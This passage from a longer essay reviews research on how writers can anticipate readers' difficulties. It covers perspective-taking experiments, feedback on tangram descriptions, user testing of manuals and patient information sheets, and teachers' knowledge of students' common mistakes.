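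Asking about every statement cut the average error by about 40 per cent. Imagining the partner's day increased it by about 17 per cent, a significant difference. Exact predictions also fell, but that could be chance. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, and answers would probably reveal more in a subject where one idea builds on the next. But a writer who learns that readers don't know one technical term can't assume much about whether they know the others.

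People in all five groups were about equally confident, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. So someone who has only imagined the audience is unlikely to notice that anything is missing.

The harm from imagining another person's view may not carry over to experts. Couples tend to agree, so assuming that a partner shares one's opinion is often accurate, and moving away from that assumption can make the guess worse. An expert writing for beginners knows more than they do, so moving away from the expert's own view should usually help. Eyal and colleagues make this point about any situation with a known gap between two people. However, the voicemail stories that Damen and colleagues used involved such a gap, and thinking about the listener did not help there either. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, concludes that changing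 how people make these inferences helps only in very specific circumstances. It recommends getting the other person's perspective instead.

### Telling writers how readers did

Writers can rarely question every reader, but they can find out how a few of them fared with a draft. Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher studied this kind of feedback in two sets of experiments, published in 1992 and 1993. *The Role of Readers in Writing Development* (Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiments in its survey of ways to teach writing.

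College students wrote descriptions of tangrams, which are figures made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle. Readers then used the descriptions to pick out each figure from several that looked similar. In the first experiment, half the writers learned how well their readers had done. These writers improved their descriptions when they revised them, while the others did not. In the second experiment, half the writers received two rounds of feedback on their descriptions of one set of figures, and then everyone described a new set. The writers who had received feedback described the new figures better too.

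In the 1993 experiments, half the writers did the readers' task themselves, using other people's descriptions to choose figures, while the other half did an unrelated task. Only those who had done the readers' task improved their own descriptions. The examples of other people's writing they saw might have taught them what to do, but a third experiment showed that the examples did not explain the improvement. Psychologists often call doing the readers' task perspective-taking. Unlike the exercises that failed, it let writers experience a reader's difficulties instead of asking them to imagine being a reader.

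Holliway (2002), in *Perspective-taking in Young Writer's Descriptive Writing*, tried both methods with 154 American pupils in the fifth and ninth grades. Each pupil described three tangrams, revised the descriptions a week later, and described three new tangrams the week after that. Before revising, every pupil learned whether a reader had matched each description to the right figure. One group received only this feedback. A second group also read and rated three descriptions by another pupil, and a third tried to match three such descriptions to the right figures, as the readers had.

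The table shows how many of the three figures readers identified correctly. It combines Holliway's averages for the two grades, weighted by the number of pupils.

| Group | Pupils | First drafts | Revisions | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 43 | 1.95 | 2.28 | 1.93 |
| Feedback and rating | 56 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.34 |
| Feedback and the readers' task | 55 | 1.67 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

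Holliway found a significant improvement only in the group that did the readers' task, and concluded that this task helped most. But that group had the lowest scores on the first drafts, which pupils wrote before the groups did different tasks. Its revisions were no better than the other groups', and its new descriptions were about as good as those of the pupils who had rated other people's work. Holliway assigned pupils to the groups at random, so the low starting score was probably due to chance, and some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

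Both groups that read other people's attempts finished ahead of the pupils who received only feedback, which gives some support to reading such attempts, by whichever method. One pupil, looking back at the pictures after reading other children's descriptions, explained the benefit: "I can't see the pictures they see." Traxler and Gernsbacher's third experiment is better evidence that doing the readers' task has a benefit of its own.

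### Why this feedback worked

Feedback did not improve students' estimates of earnings forecasts in the experiment by Camerer and colleagues. A student who learned that the average forecast was lower than she had guessed still did not know how the forecasters had read the report, and the next report was about a different company. A writer who learns that readers chose the wrong figure can compare the description with the picture to look for the detail that misled them, then correct it and test the description again.

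In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen and colleagues tested how much the content of feedback matters. In the first experiment, 142 students read stories and judged how listeners would understand ambiguous voicemails. Some students then learned whether their judgment was correct, while others read only how the listener had understood the message. Both kinds of feedback led to equal corrections on the story at hand, although Damen and colleagues had expected the explicit verdict to produce more. Only the listener's interpretation reduced the bias on later stories.

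This makes Traxler and Gernsbacher's 1992 result a little surprising, since their writers learned only how well readers had done. College students may have been able to work out the rest by comparing their descriptions with the figures. Holliway's pupils were much younger and received this kind of feedback only once. Those who received nothing else described new figures no better than the first ones.

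Richer feedback has helped younger writers. In experiments by Sato and Matsushima (2006), which Rijlaarsdam and colleagues also describe, writers described a geometric figure and readers tried to draw it. Telling ninth-graders to keep their audience in mind did not improve their texts, but verbal and visual feedback from seventh-grade readers did. Revising also helped the writers with later tasks. Unlike a score, a reader's wrong drawing can show the writer where the description failed.

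Karen Schriver gave writing students even more detailed information. The students read transcripts of readers thinking aloud as they struggled with a badly written text, then practiced revising the text to remove the difficulties. The course had ten lessons over about six weeks. Schriver compared it with classes that used more familiar methods, such as checklists for analysing an audience, comments from fellow students and role-playing.

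Students who had worked with the transcripts became significantly better at noticing where missing information would cause trouble and at describing problems from the reader's side. They also paid more attention to problems that affected a whole text. According to Rijlaarsdam and colleagues, they could anticipate difficulties in texts that no reader had yet commented on. The transcripts may have supplied the kind of clues that Tullis and Feder's students lacked. But these results concern how well students could find problems, and a student who has found one may still not know how to fix it.

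### Watching people use a text

User testing means watching members of the intended audience use a text or product, recording where they fail, and revising it. Technical and business writers often do this before publishing their documents. In his writing guide *The Sense of Style* (2014), the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends a simple version in which writers show a draft to people like their intended readers and find out whether those people can follow it.

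Michel Couzijn tested a more thorough version on school pupils. He taught each pupil a simple physics experiment, using equipment such as a bottle, a cork, a funnel and a straw, until the pupil could do it without a mistake and explain how it worked. The pupil, now a newly trained expert, then wrote a manual so that a classmate who was a beginner could do the same.

Other pupils tried to follow the manuals while thinking aloud, and Couzijn filmed them. Three weeks after writing their manuals, some of the writers watched films of two readers and then revised. A control group revised without watching anybody. Rijlaarsdam and colleagues, who include Couzijn, report the improvement from first draft to revision as effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations:

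| What the writers saw before revising | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Readers using another pupil's manual | 0.47 |
| Readers using the writer's own manual | 1.74 |
| Readers using the writer's own manual, with written comments | 2.56 |

All three groups did significantly better than the control group. Watching just two readers helped, and it helped far more when the readers were using the writer's own text. A writer can learn from a film of somebody else's readers that people misread manuals, but not which step is missing from the writer's own manual.

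The pupils also seem to have learned something about manuals in general. Three weeks later, Couzijn asked them to write to a new classmate about how to write a manual. Those who had watched their own readers and received written comments gave much more advice than the other groups, with an effect size of 2.33. Couzijn did not ask them to write a manual on another subject, so we don't know whether they would have written a better one.

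Effects this large are unusual in education. Watching readers may help less with long documents or experienced writers, since these pupils wrote about a single short procedure and could see it fail on film. A similar study by De Jong (2006), using another physics experiment, suggests that part of the improvement comes from looking again at one's own work. Pupils who were explicitly prompted to revise, without seeing any readers, improved by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for those who watched readers.

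What people do while they watch also matters. Sonnenschein and Whitehurst had six-year-olds watch two dolls play a game in which one described an object and the other had to find it. Children who also had to judge whether the description was clear, and whether the listener had chosen correctly, became very good at speaking and listening. Those who watched without judging benefited much less. A writer watching a reader could do the equivalent by noting each failure and the sentence that caused it.

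Writers can learn more from watching readers than from playing the reader themselves. Rijlaarsdam and Braaksma had pupils aged 12 and 13 write letters of complaint to an imaginary sweet company that owed them cinema tickets. Some of the pupils then acted as the company's managers and chose the most convincing letters, while others listened and noted the managers' reasons. When everyone revised, the listeners' letters improved by 1.30 standard deviations and the managers' by 0.30. These letters had to persuade rather than explain, so the result may not apply to manuals.

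User testing has also improved documents for patients. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011) ran a randomised trial of an information sheet for people deciding whether to join a clinical trial. Readers had to find particular facts in it and show that they understood them. These are separate tests, because a reader can find the right paragraph and still misunderstand it. People who read the version revised after user testing did better than those who read the original.

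It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the testing. The testing showed where readers had trouble, but skilled writers and designers then had to produce something clearer. A good editor who had never met a reader might have made some of the same changes. Separating the two effects would require a third version, revised with equal skill by somebody who had not seen the test results. Couzijn's study comes closer to this, because pupils in every group revised their own work and only some of them had seen readers. Its control group shows that the pupils who watched readers were not just benefiting from a second attempt.

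### Teachers who know the common mistakes

In *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms* (2013), Philip Sadler and colleagues examined whether students learn more from teachers who know which mistakes students make. They gave the same multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 students, and tested the students several times during the school year. For each question, the teachers had to give the correct answer and predict which wrong answer students would choose most often.

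On questions with one very popular wrong answer, students learned much more if their teacher could identify that answer than if the teacher knew only the correct one. On other questions, the teacher's knowledge of the subject was enough to account for the larger gains. Teachers who knew the science did not always know where students would go wrong, and knowing this seemed to matter most where students already held a mistaken belief.

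Sadler and colleagues did not assign teachers to learn about these mistakes, so they could not show that the knowledge caused the gains. Teachers who listen closely to their students may learn the common mistakes but also teach well for other reasons. A teacher who spends more time on a topic may hear more wrong answers and also give students more practice. The difference in gains between the two kinds of question makes general teaching skill a less likely explanation, since a better teacher should get better results on both. It does not rule out differences in how teachers handled particular topics.

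A stronger test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of teachers their students' most common wrong answers before a course, then compare what their classes learned with what other teachers' classes learned. The teachers might also need to see how students arrived at those answers, because a list of beginners' problems did not help the experts in Hinds's study.
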